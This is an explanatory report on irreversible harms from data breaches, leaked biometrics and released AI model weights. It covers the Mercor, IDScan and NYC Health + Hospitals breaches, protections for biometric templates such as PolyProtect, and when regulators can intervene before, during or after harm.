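# Irreversible harms from leaked data and released AI models, and when regulators should act

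## What makes a harm irreversible, and when the law can act

An irreversible harm is one that no later action can undo at an acceptable cost. The term also covers a loss of control that leads to such harm, as when a thief copies a company's files and the company can't retrieve every copy. The standard example is a leaked fingerprint, which a person can't change the way they could change a leaked password. *The Legal Landscape of BIPA Preemption* (2024), a law review article on Illinois's biometric privacy law, describes two fictional characters, Jack and Jill, whose body scans leak from their school laptops and, in Jack's case, also from the time clock at a pizza parlour. They could have reset leaked passwords and hoped to do so in time, but they can't reset their voices, faces or fingerprints.

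The Illinois General Assembly relied on the same contrast when it wrote that law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act. In its findings, *740 ILCS 14/5*, it distinguished biometrics from social security numbers, which a victim can change, and concluded, in the text FindLaw reproduces, that after a leak "the individual has no recourse". That slightly overstates the matter, since engineers can sometimes replace a scanner's stored numerical summary of a fingerprint, though not the finger itself.

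Artificial intelligence (AI) has added to the things that can leak. A developer builds an AI model from *training data*, such as text, photographs or medical records. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Thieves can copy the training data or the weights, the model can retain personal details from the data, and the developer may publish the weights on purpose. All of these are hard to undo, though some are harder than others.

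### A matter of degree

Taken literally, every act is irreversible, because time runs one way. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) gives the example of Jones, who plays tennis one afternoon instead of working and can never get that afternoon back. Whether an act counts as irreversible also depends on how we describe it. A government that builds a highway in May can tear it up later, but it cannot go back and use the land for something else in May.

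Sunstein suggests treating irreversibility as a continuum and asking what reversal would cost. A felled forest can grow back, slowly and at great expense, but no amount of money can bring back people killed by air pollution. Some irreversible losses are minor. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, yet no one proposes special precautions against it. Sunstein adds that some losses differ in kind from money, so no payment can replace what was lost, and gives the extinction of a species as an example. The exposure of someone's psychiatric notes may be another.

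Courts use the related idea of irreparable harm. Sunstein (2017), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, includes under this idea cases where someone takes steps to restore the earlier position but outsiders can never know whether those steps were enough. This matters for stolen data because a hospital that pays a thief to delete patient files cannot check whether the thief kept a copy.

Some regulators have written degrees of reversibility into their rules. Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, before they automate an administrative decision. An earlier version graded impacts from "reversible and brief" to "irreversible and perpetual". The May 2026 version no longer has those phrases, but the Secretariat still considers the duration and reversibility of a decision. In the European Union,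 the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is a voluntary code for developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. Its definition of "difficult or impossible to reverse" covers both changes that would take "extraordinary effort, resources, or time to remediate" and changes that nothing can remedy.

The EU AI Act sets a firmer rule. Under *Article 7*, when the European Commission decides whether to add a use of AI to the high-risk list, it must consider how easily an outcome can be corrected or reversed. It may never treat damage to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Data protection is a fundamental right in EU law, so this blunt rule puts a privacy breach that a company repairs within the hour in the same category as a death. However, it also means the Commission doesn't have to argue over every promised fix.

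### Why copies resist recall

A thief who steals a file makes a copy, which takes almost no effort and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice for months, whereas a gallery would notice a missing painting. The thief can pass on further copies just as easily, and no one keeps a list of who holds them. If the police find a stolen painting, the thief no longer has it, but deleting one copy of a file has no effect on the others, and any remaining copy can be copied again.

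The more people hold a file, the less likely a recall is to remove every copy. Suppose that 100 people hold a file and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of deleting it on request. The chance that no copy survives is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 holders, it is about 1 in 23,000. Real holders are probably less likely to delete the file. A recall can still make the file scarcer and harder for a casual searcher to find, which helps when the harm depends on how many people have it.

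An organisation can list every holder of a file as long as the file stays inside the organisation. Developers who sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* commit to keeping a registry of every device and location that stores their unreleased weights, and to setting up alerts for copying to devices they do not manage. The registry does not help them find a copy that has left the company.

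How much control a developer keeps over a model therefore depends on how other people access it. With a *hosted model*, users send inputs to the provider's servers and receive outputs, but the weights stay on those servers. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that the provider can still update the safety filters, cut off a user's access, monitor how people use the model, or shut the system down. With *open weights*, anyone can download the weights and run the model on their own machines, and the provider loses all of these powers. A developer may also choose an intermediate arrangement, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or releasing a model in stages so that problems have time to appear.

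The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes open-weight releases, without qualification, as irreversible. That is true of the files themselves. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that the company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a system in which users pass pieces of a file directly to one another so that no single party controls the distribution. A download site such as Hugging Face can remove a model's weights, but people who already have them can keep sharing them.

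The use of the weights is easier to restrict. As NTIA points out, large and heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a takedown request. A small model on someone's laptop has no such operator. So a court or regulator may be able to make a very large published model harder to run at scale, even though it cannot get the weights back.

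### The event and the injury

Debates about AI often conflate two things that can each be permanent. One is a release or leak, as when model weights become public or a stranger obtains a database. The other is an injury that nobody can repair, such as a death.

Mixtral's release became irreversible once users had begun to download and share the weights, whether or not anyone ever came to harm through the model. The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, supports open weights but similarly accepts in *Responsibility follows control*, a post on dri.es, that the release of a sufficiently dangerous model could be the last moment at which anyone had meaningful control. As of July 2026, the founder had seen no public evidence that an open-weight model made catastrophic harm much easier. This is one observer's reading, and "catastrophic" here means mass casualties or something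 comparable, so it doesn't cover fraud or everyday abuse.

An irreversible injury can also occur without a leak or release. Suppose a hosted chatbot tells a patient the wrong dose of a medicine and the patient dies. The death is permanent even though the provider still has sole possession of the weights and can correct the model that evening or withdraw it altogether.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* sets different reporting deadlines for different types of harm. Developers must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that their model was involved. They have five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes the *exfiltration* of weights (copying them out of a system without permission), ten days for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to someone's health. The deadline for stolen weights is shorter than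 the one for a death, plausibly because a prompt warning about stolen weights can still prevent injuries, whereas a report of a death comes too late to help the person who died.

AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes the open release of a dangerous model as creating a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk is permanent, but the injuries have not happened yet and some are preventable. AISI treats the lag between the best closed models and open-weight ones as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the strongest hosted models can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before similar hacking abilities become available without the same safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the lag in general capabilities at less than a year.

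### Four questions for grading a case

How far a loss can be reversed depends on four questions. Can anyone find the copies? Can a court or regulator compel the holders to delete them? Does the information lose its value with time? Can the exposed person or system change so that the copies no longer matter? The answers below are typical, but individual cases will differ.

| What has leaked | Can anyone find the copies? | Can anyone compel the holders? | Does it lose value with time? | Can the person or system change instead? |
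|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, as soon as the owner changes it | Yes, within minutes |
| Identity document | Rarely | Rarely | Partly: the document expires, but the date of birth on it stays true | Partly: an office can issue a new document or number |
| Fingerprint | Rarely | Only known holders, such as an employer | Very little over a lifetime | Not the finger, though sometimes the stored summary of it |
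| A model's training data | Sometimes, if a known company has them | Known companies, but not anonymous thieves | It varies: prices date quickly, medical histories slowly | Seldom, for the people whom the data describe |
| Published weights | On the main download sites, but not on private machines | Large hosts and data centres, but few private users | Commercially yes, as newer models appear; the model's abilities stay the same | Partly: defenders can repair systems that the model could help to attack |

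These are alternative routes to repair, and one can be enough. A leaked password does about as badly as a fingerprint in the first two columns, but it does better in the last one because its owner can change it, if they act before the thief does. Knowing that nobody can recover the copies is therefore not enough to tell how permanent the harm is.

Published model weights are the hardest case to grade. A five-year-old model can still do whatever it could do when it was released, but how much danger it adds depends on circumstances such as what other tools people can get and whether defenders have repaired the likely targets. Repair works well for software, where an engineer can fix a flaw and send out an update, but much less well for biological threats, because vaccines and stockpiles take far longer to prepare.

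None of the four questions measures how serious a loss is. The details of someone's grocery order may circulate for ever and hurt nobody.

### Before, during and after

The law can intervene at three moments. *Ex ante* intervention comes before the event, through measures such as a licence, a test or a duty to assess risks. Canada's questionnaire is an ex ante measure, which departments complete at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production. *Interim* intervention comes while a court or regulator is still deciding the case. It is usually an order that keeps things as they are so that the final ruling does not come too late. American courts grant a preliminary injunction, the usual order of this kind, only if the plaintiff shows that irreparable harm is likely without it, and Sunstein notes that the harm must also be serious. *Ex post* intervention comes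 after the harm and includes damages, fines and orders to delete data.

An injury can come months after the event that causes it, so an order issued too late to prevent the event may still prevent the injury. For example, a regulator who learns that a model's weights have leaked cannot recover them but can still warn the hospitals and power companies whose systems the model might help someone attack.

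It also matters when a regulator's powers begin. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not take enforcement action, such as recalling a model, until 2 August 2026. If a developer had broken the rules by publishing weights in the autumn of 2025, the Commission could not have recalled the model until people had been downloading it for most of a year. The delay would have mattered less with a hosted model, because the provider could still have switched it off.

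If later correction is impossible, regulators have to decide how much earlier to act, and acting earlier means relying on weaker evidence. NTIA warns that evidence strong enough to justify restricting model weights might emerge only after developers have built or released models with dangerous capabilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system in which the degree of openness would depend on demonstrated safety and on context, but someone would still have to judge when a developer had demonstrated enough safety.

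Early restrictions also cause harm. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) weighs the acute misuse that opening some models' weights might enable against the harm to open science and the concentration of power that might result from keeping others closed. Sunstein argues that in environmental regulation every option may cause irreversible losses, and that even delaying an oil project by five years causes a permanent loss. Similarly, if a regulator keeps a diagnostic model off the market for a year, the harm may be irreversible for patients who needed it and could not wait.

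## Stolen training data and identity documents

In a data theft, an intruder typically gets into a system, copies files and demands money from the owner in return for silence or deletion. If the owner refuses, and sometimes even if the owner pays, the intruder publishes or sells the files, and the buyers can resell them. The order varies, and some thieves sell the files without first demanding money from the owner.

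The owner can be sure of preventing the loss only by shutting the intruder out before any files leave. After the files are copied, police may still seize the thief's computers, but they can't confirm that no other copy exists. Once several anonymous buyers have the full set, recovery is no longer realistic.

Some thieves sell records one at a time. *ID Theft Service Resold Access to USInfoSearch Data* (Dissent, 2023) relays a report by the security journalist Brian Krebs about an automated service on the messaging app Telegram. The service used hacked accounts at a data broker to sell background reports on almost any American for $8 to $40 each. Such a thief has a reason to keep the full database private, because a customer who had all of it could set up a rival service.

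### The Mercor breach

Mercor, a San Francisco company, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data for AI developers. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It therefore held its contractors' personal records, including recorded job interviews, and may also have held information about how its customers train their models.

The attackers reached Mercor through software that thousands of companies use, Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). A hacking group called TeamPCP planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free library for connecting applications to AI services. The code collected passwords and access keys from systems that installed it. LiteLLM's developers suspected that someone had taken over an account that could publish new versions, Smalley reported in *Mercor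 confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. The malicious versions were available only briefly, but programmers typically download the library millions of times a day.

On 30 March 2026 the extortion gang Lapsus$ claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples that appeared to include internal messages and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. *Mercor Data Breach*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms suing Mercor, breaks the data down into about 3 terabytes of interview recordings and identity documents, 939 gigabytes of source code and internal data, and 211 gigabytes of candidate records, some with Social Security numbers. The firm's complaint takes these figures from press reports. Those reports relied on court filings and the hackers' own claims, as The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training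 secrets at risk* (2026) shows, so the lawsuit does not independently confirm the figures.

Kannegieter writes in *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* that the alleged asking price was $1 million for non-exclusive use, meaning the seller could keep selling the same files to other people.

Mercor has confirmed much less. In its *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), a letter dated 25 June, Mercor told contractors that an intruder had accessed some of its systems between 24 and 30 March and downloaded personal data. In a public update the same day, Mercor (2026) said the breach involved sensitive information about "a very limited subset" of its nearly five million experts. It reported no evidence of fraud and a very limited effect on customers' information. The first class action, filed on 1 April, alleged that more than 40,000 people were exposed. Forty thousand is less than 1 per cent of five million,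 so both descriptions could be right. Mercor did not give the total volume of data taken or mention a ransom in the letter or the update.

Meta suspended its work with Mercor within days. OpenAI kept its projects running while it investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Meta later ended the relationship, Teiss reported in *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. But Mercor said in June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. That can be true only if Mercor does not count Meta as a frontier lab.

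Contractors had filed at least seven class actions by 22 April, the Wall Street Journal reported (Bindley, *USA*, 2026). Mercor called their claims speculative and said it would contest them. The breach does not seem to have put off investors. By July the company was in talks to raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, double that of nine months earlier (Dina, *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, 2026).

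### The IDScan breach

IDScan, a company in Louisiana, checks identity documents for car rental firms, cannabis shops and other businesses. A clerk scans a customer's driving licence, and IDScan stores the scan on its servers to help with later checks.

On 1 September 2026, KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported that a new criminal marketplace called Nexus was selling such scans. The seller claimed to have documents on more than 170 million people in the United States and Canada, including 153 million driving licences. A blank search returned about 11.5 million pages with roughly 15 results on each, which matches the claim. Krebs also searched for friends and relatives, with their permission. All nine people whose licences turned up had travelled on or close to the dates stamped on their scans. This is good evidence that the scans were genuine, but the sample is too small to confirm the total.

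IDScan's own estimate is far lower. It told the Illinois attorney general on 17 September that 13 to 15 million people were affected (Whittaker, *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach*, 2026). A later filing listed 13 million (Gonzales, *IDScan Breach Filing*, 2026). Repeat customers might explain part of the gap, but they would need to average more than ten records each to explain all of it. IDScan did not say how it reached its estimate, and it had not seen all the stolen data.

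IDScan learned of the breach around 1 September, partly from the FBI, when the scans were already on sale. It said the intruders had had access since April, while the seller claimed to have been copying data for over a year. The number of licences on Nexus rose by nearly 400,000 in a single day, which suggests the copying was still going on when Krebs looked. Shutting the intruders out in September was therefore worth doing, as it protected people whose licences IDScan had not yet scanned.

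Deleting scans sooner would have protected other people. Krebs found a scan of his own licence on Nexus, dated June 2025, when he had rented a car. If the intruders first got in on 1 April 2026, as IDScan believes, the company had kept that scan for at least nine months, and deleting it after the rental would have prevented its theft.

### What a victim can replace

Once a victim has a new licence or passport number, a business that checks numbers against the issuer's records will reject a scan of the old document, but a business that only looks at the image may still accept it. Some records on Nexus also included infrared and ultraviolet scans, which might help a forger imitate security features that an ordinary photograph doesn't capture.

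It isn't obvious who should pay for the new documents. After a breach in 2022, the Australian phone company Optus agreed to pay for replacement passports. Mercor's letter contains no similar offer, so a contractor who wants a new licence will probably have to pay for it unless the state waives its fee or a court makes Mercor pay. If a new licence cost $25, replacing 13 million would cost $325 million, not counting the time people spend in queues.

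A new licence still shows the same date of birth and face, and usually the same name and address. Larry Baldwin, a researcher at the security firm Cybera, told KrebsOnSecurity that the sale endangered people fleeing domestic violence and people in witness protection. Even if they change their names and alter their appearance, image-matching software can still recognise them. A pursuer with an old photograph and access to the scans might find the new name and address. The victim could move again, but that costs far more than replacing a card.

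Nobody can reissue a recorded interview, which captures a person's face and voice along with what they said about their work.

### What the usual responses repair

A company that discovers an intruder usually starts by changing its passwords and access keys. This fully fixes the theft of a key if the company acts before the thief uses it. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which a former Uber driver alleges that an intruder used compromised credentials in October 2026 to reach images of drivers' licences. The driver blames the AI company Fireworks AI, which allegedly controlled access to the storage. New keys protect data the intruder has not yet copied, but they have no effect on any copies already made.

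Notifying victims recovers nothing either, but it lets them protect themselves, so delay matters. Mercor emailed its contractors in early April that it was investigating an incident, but didn't tell them which of their data the intruder had downloaded until late June, almost three months after the intrusion. It explained that an accurate review had taken time. IDScan posted a notice on its website on 4 September, but Smalley reported in *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (2026) that the page instructed search engines not to list it. Few victims were therefore likely to come across it.

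Both companies also offered free credit monitoring. Mercor's covers one credit bureau for 24 months and alerts contractors the day their credit file changes. By then someone may already have applied for a loan in the contractor's name, so the alert can limit fraud but rarely prevents it.

A credit freeze works earlier, by stopping a bureau from releasing a person's credit report without permission. A lender who relies on the report is then unlikely to approve a fraudster's application. American bureaus must provide freezes for free, but victims have to contact all three and, according to Mercor's letter, supply a copy of an identity document, even though their identity documents have just leaked. A freeze can also delay the victim's own applications for loans, jobs or housing, and it doesn't protect against stalkers because they don't need a credit report.

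Takedowns make stolen data harder to buy. Nexus went offline soon after Krebs published his report, though it isn't clear why. Krebs later told a reader that nobody he knew had a copy of the database. If Nexus sold only individual records, its operators may still be the only criminals with the full set, and the closure may have spared many people whose records had not yet been sold. But the operators could reopen under another name. The U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Mexico, announced in *U.S. Government Seizes Online Marketplaces Selling Fraudulent Identity Documents* that American authorities had also seized the web domains of VerifTools, a shop for counterfeit identity documents. The seizure did not recover the documents that customers had already bought and could use to get past identity checks.

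The remaining option is to pay the thief for a promise to delete the data. Some thieves have broken that promise. When Britain's National Crime Agency and its partners took over the systems of the ransomware gang LockBit in February 2024, they found data from victims who had paid. PowerSchool, an American company that stores school records, paid a ransom after a breach in December 2024. In May 2025, someone used the same data to demand money from individual school districts.

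Two cases can't establish how often thieves break a promise to delete stolen files, and a reliable rate may be impossible to measure because victims can't verify deletion. Gangs have some reason to keep their word, since future victims won't pay a gang known for breaking it. That reason weakens when a gang breaks up or shares its files. TeamPCP had publicly said it intended to work with other extortion groups, and a promise from Lapsus$ to Mercor would not have bound TeamPCP. Payment may keep files off a public website for a while, which can matter a great deal to a patient or a child, but the owner still has to plan as though the thief kept a copy.

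### Why a lost secret stays lost

The Mercor breach threatened AI developers in a different way. The Next Web reported that the breach may have exposed how Mercor's customers select their data, instruct people to label it and plan their training. These methods are valuable partly because rivals don't know them, and a developer can't make them secret again after a leak, even though it can keep using them.

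A court can order a known competitor not to use stolen information, but that does little against an anonymous buyer or a company in a country whose courts won't enforce the order. The developer may also struggle to prove that a rival's model improved because of the stolen files rather than the rival's own research. American law protects a trade secret only while it is not generally known, so wide publication usually ends that protection, though a sale to one buyer may not.

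It is uncertain how much the developers lost in this case. Kannegieter compares the alleged $1 million price with the more than $1.5 million that Mercor pays its contractors every day, and suggests that the data may have cost many times its price to produce. But the price of a non-exclusive copy is a poor guide to the data's value, because the seller can sell the same files repeatedly and each buyer knows that competitors may have them too. Kannegieter also acknowledges that it is unclear how much of the stolen material was training data made by experts and how much was information about the experts.

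Training methods also go out of date. Instructions for labelling data may be worth little to a rival once developers have moved on to better techniques, so the commercial damage can fade within a few years even though the leak can't be undone.

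## Leaked fingerprints, faces and irises

A leaked fingerprint stays useful to a thief for most of its owner's life, whereas stolen training methods may be worth little within a few years. How useful the fingerprint is depends on the form in which it leaked. A recognition system may store a picture of the finger, a numerical summary of the picture, or a scrambled version of the summary. The system's operator can sometimes make a leaked summary useless, but nobody can do the same for a leaked picture.

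### How a system recognises a person

Recognition begins with enrolment, when a scanner or camera captures a finger, face or iris and software converts the image into a *biometric template*, the numerical summary that the system stores and compares. A fingerprint template typically records where the ridges end or fork. A face template is usually a list of several hundred numbers, computed by a neural network so that two photographs of the same person give similar numbers.

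When the person returns, the system captures a new picture, computes a new template and accepts the person if the new template's distance from the stored one is below a set threshold. The threshold has to allow some difference, because lighting, angle and pressure vary from one picture to the next. Loosening it reduces wrongful rejections but lets in more strangers. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026), in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect*, set one face recognition model to accept 1 in 1,000 comparisons between strangers. At that setting, it wrongly rejected 0.1 per cent of genuine pairs photographed under controlled conditions and 1.4 per cent of those photographed in cars.

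This tolerance makes templates harder to protect than passwords. A careful website stores only a *hash* of each password, a scrambled value that is hard to unscramble and that changes completely if one character of the password changes. Hashing works for passwords because people type exactly the same one each time, but two pictures of a face almost never give exactly the same template. A system can encrypt templates instead, but as Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) point out in *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, it has to keep the decryption key somewhere, so a thief who takes everything it stores gets the key too.

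### The NYC Health + Hospitals breach

An intruder stole fingerprints and palm prints, along with medical records, from New York City's public hospital system. NYC Health + Hospitals (2026) said in its *Notice of Data Breach*, dated 24 March, that the intruder had access to some of its systems from about 25 November 2025 to 11 February 2026 and copied files. The intruder apparently got in through a breach at an outside vendor. The hospital system noticed suspicious activity on 2 February and said it secured its network immediately, but by its own dates the intruder had access for nine more days.

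The hospital system didn't say in the notice how many people were affected, but it reported at least 1.8 million to the federal health department, according to Biometric Update's *Data breach exposes medical, financial, biometric data of 1.8 million* (2026). The number whose fingerprints were stolen may be much smaller, because the hospital system said that the stolen data varied from person to person. Some coverage, such as The Next Web's *Hackers stole fingerprints and medical data from 1.8 million people*, could give the impression that everyone's prints were taken. Biometric Update observed that it is also unclear whether the prints came from staff, job applicants or patients, and why the hospitals kept them.

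In late July the extortion group LeakNet published screenshots and claimed to have 11 terabytes of data on more than 12 million people. Nobody has confirmed either figure, according to SC Media's *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026).

The hospital system offered 24 months of credit monitoring to anyone who had been a patient or worker since 2020. Kroll, which runs the service, also provides fraud advice and an investigator for victims of identity theft. These services may help someone whose Social Security number leaked, but they wouldn't detect someone using a copied fingerprint to open a door lock. The hospital system reset the passwords of compromised accounts but announced no equivalent step for the fingerprints.

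It also did not say whether the intruder stole fingerprint images or templates, which victims need to know to judge how lasting the loss is. In June, Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate HELP Committee (2026), sent the hospital system seven questions about its security and its notices to victims, but he did not ask about this.

### What a leaked template gives away

A leaked picture is the most lasting loss because a thief can use it to compute a template for any system that recognises the same trait, including systems not yet built. The thief may also be able to fool a system by showing the picture to its camera. Prabhakar and colleagues cite reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could fool the face unlock on a large share of phones. Better systems check for signs of a live person.

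A plain face template, meaning one stored without protection, is a list of numbers that can contain nearly everything recognition software uses to recognise someone. Prabhakar and colleagues showed this by rebuilding faces from the templates of 1,000 people in each of three photograph collections, using a method they had developed on other people's photographs. The recognition model accepted the rebuilt face as the original person in 99.9 to 100 per cent of attempts, whereas it accepted a random stranger's face about 1 per cent of the time. The rebuilt pictures were only 64 pixels wide, and the researchers gave them directly to the software rather than holding them up to a camera, so the experiment doesn't show that a thief could use one to get through a guarded door.

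Bhatta, King and Bowyer (2025), in *Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates*, argue, however, that rebuilding a face from a template requires precise knowledge of the recognition model's design and training. The results of Prabhakar and colleagues count against this, because they assume only that the thief can run pictures through the system and see the resulting templates. Someone who steals a database won't always be able to do that. But several strong face recognition models are free to download, and if the operator uses one of them unchanged, the thief can download the same model.

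### Replacing a template

A template is *revocable* if the operator can cancel and replace it. To make this possible, the system transforms the template before storing it, using a *key*, a set of numbers that the operator can change. At each later visit, the system transforms the new template with the same key and compares the result with the stored version. If the database leaks, the operator cancels the old record, chooses a new key and enrols the person again.

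ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, sets out what such a scheme should achieve:

- **Non-invertibility:** nobody should be able to rebuild the original trait from the stored template. The standard's own word for this is "irreversibility".
- **Unlinkability:** nobody should be able to tell that templates in two databases belong to the same person.
- **Renewability:** the operator should be able to cancel a template and issue a new one from the same trait.

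Bhatta and colleagues also list a requirement that protection should not make recognition less accurate. This is hard to combine with non-invertibility, because the information that lets a system recognise someone also helps a thief rebuild the face.

A simplified version of PolyProtect, the method that Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues studied, shows how replacement works. Suppose a face template has only four numbers: 0.5, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The system takes them in pairs, *a* and *b*, and combines each pair into one number. Key A uses the formula 2*a* + 10*b*². The first pair gives 2 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.2² = 1.4, and the second gives 2 × 0.4 + 10 × 0.6² = 4.4, so the system stores (1.4, 4.4). Key B uses 20*a*² − 5*b* and gives (4.0, 0.2) for the same face. On a later visit, the camera produces a slightly different template.

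| | At enrolment | On a later visit | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original template | (0.5, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6) | 0.1 |
| Transformed with key A | (1.4, 4.4) | (1.9, 4.4) | 0.5 |
| Transformed with key B | (4.0, 0.2) | (3.5, 0.2) | 0.5 |

If the system accepts any total difference up to 1, the person passes under either key. Suppose a thief steals (1.4, 4.4) and the operator switches to key B. The stolen template differs from the new one by 2.6 + 4.2 = 6.8, so the system rejects it.

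The thief can't calculate the original template exactly either, even with key A, because infinitely many pairs of numbers could have produced 1.4. But a guess that falls within the threshold is enough.

### How well the protection holds

The real PolyProtect takes a face template of 512 numbers and combines them five at a time. In its most compact form it stores 103 numbers, which leaves a thief with 103 equations and 512 unknowns. For this reason, its designers concluded in 2022 that it was theoretically impossible to invert. They also tried an attack on it, but not the strongest one available.

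In 2026 Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues tried a stronger attack on the templates of 604 people from three collections, using two face recognition models. They assumed that the thief knew the method and every person's key, though many real thieves would know less. With randomly chosen keys, between 68.5 and 100 per cent of attempts recovered a template close enough to pass as the original, at a threshold that lets through 1 in 1,000 strangers. They then had the software test each key before use and discard any whose protection it could undo. This cut the attack's success rate to between 0 and 4.4 per cent.

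The safer keys made recognition worse. At the setting the researchers recommend, the system wrongly rejected between 0.9 and 8.5 per cent of pairs of samples from the same person, compared with 0.1 to 1.1 per cent under random keys. The worst result came from photographs taken in cars. Finding a key took about 25 to 30 minutes per person in the largest collection, although an operator could prepare keys in advance. The team is developing the method for distributing humanitarian aid, where a wrong rejection could leave someone without food until staff correct the error.

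A leaked template can become more dangerous as attacks improve. An operator who used random keys in 2022 had reason to think the templates were safe. If a thief copied them that year, the operator could switch to better keys in 2026, but the stolen copies would still have the weak protection.

Prabhakar and colleagues also found weaknesses in older schemes. They rebuilt acceptable faces in 61 to 99.8 per cent of attempts against three versions of an existing protection method. Against another design, they used two protected records made from the same picture to recover the original template exactly in all 1,000 tests. An operator who revokes a record and issues a replacement from the same stored picture creates such a pair, and both records may leak. The researchers' attacks on a new scheme of their own did no better than chance. However, that scheme accepted 4.0 to 5.4 per cent of strangers,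 compared with 0.6 to 1.5 per cent without protection. That error rate would be far too high for a bank unless it also required something else, such as a card.

Bhatta and colleagues propose replacing the recognition model rather than transforming the template. They trained ten copies of each of three network designs, using the same data and settings. For two of the designs, the copies were almost equally accurate, and the better of the two averaged 97.49 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. Yet templates from different copies did not match. The highest match score between one person's templates from two copies was below the highest score between two different people's templates from a single copy. An operator could therefore move a victim to another copy, which would make the stolen template useless for logging in.

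That proposal makes templates replaceable but stores them unprotected, so a thief might still rebuild the face and show it to the new model. Bhatta and colleagues consider a leaked face picture less pressing because most people's faces are already public. This is a fair point about faces, but few people have published a clear scan of their fingers or irises. Kevin Bowyer, one of the three, is on the advisory board of the face recognition company FaceTec.

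Unlinkability can also conflict with an operator's needs. An aid agency may need to know whether someone has registered twice, but if each registration has its own key, the two records look like different people. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026), Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues found that a duplicate check across separate keys missed about 90 per cent of repeat registrations. Giving everyone the same key solved the problem. Attacks succeeded 91 to 100 per cent of the time against randomly chosen shared keys, but only 0.5 to 3.4 per cent of the time against shared keys chosen with the team's testing method. With a shared key, however, the agency can't give one victim a new key without losing the ability to compare that person with everyone else. After a leak it would probably have to enrol everyone again, which is a major task in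 a refugee camp.

### What revocation cannot repair

Revoking a template fixes the record in only one system. If the same finger opens a phone and an office door, cancelling the office's template doesn't protect the phone. This is harmless if each system protects its template with a different key and that protection holds, but many people won't know which of their employers, banks or border agencies stored an unprotected template.

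Replacing the template also does not protect someone whose fingerprint image has leaked. The operator makes the new template from the same finger, so a good enough copy of that finger will match the new template as well as it matched the old one. That person can enrol a different finger, but people have only ten fingers and two irises.

A thief may not need to break into a database to get someone's fingerprints. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *The push to protect your fingerprints*, reports warnings that criminals could extract them from high-resolution selfies, and recalls a hacker who claimed in 2014 to have cloned the fingerprint of Ursula von der Leyen, then Germany's defence minister, from close-up press photographs. The criminals would still need access to a scanner that accepts the print, such as the victim's phone, and an expert quoted in the article calls the method possible "in theory".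 The article also covers a study of fingerprints that users can "reset", but resetting the stored template would not help against a print copied from a photograph.

Revoking a template also does not stop strangers from using a face to identify someone. They can run a leaked photograph through their own software and compare it with their own collection, as Clearview AI did with photographs from the internet before several regulators fined it. A new template from the victim's bank does not affect that comparison, so it would not help people in hiding, such as those endangered by the sale of IDScan's records.

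The operator therefore makes its most important choices at or before the first scan: whether it needs biometrics at all, whether to delete the picture once it has computed the template, and whether to keep the template on the person's own phone or card instead of in a central database. It can transform plain templates later, but only the copies it still controls. This is one reason some authorities have intervened at collection, with orders against the iris-scanning company World and an EU ban on building face databases by untargeted scraping.

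Not collecting biometrics has drawbacks too. An aid agency without them may give some families two rations and run out before it reaches others. But if numbered cards can prevent most double claims, the agency can use those instead. If its records are then stolen, it will have to reissue the cards, but the families' fingerprints will not have leaked.

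## Personal data inside trained models

A developer that trains an AI model on personal records may hold the information twice, in the training files and in the model's weights. The developer can delete the files, but nobody can reliably find and erase the weights that encode a particular person's address, because the model uses billions of weights jointly.

### How a model memorises

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in its training text. After each prediction, the training software adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar and common facts. But the adjustments can also cause *memorisation*, where one particular passage becomes so probable that the model reproduces it when a user types the words that came before it. *Quantifying Memorization Across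 Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that completes "My phone number is" with a real number from its training data.

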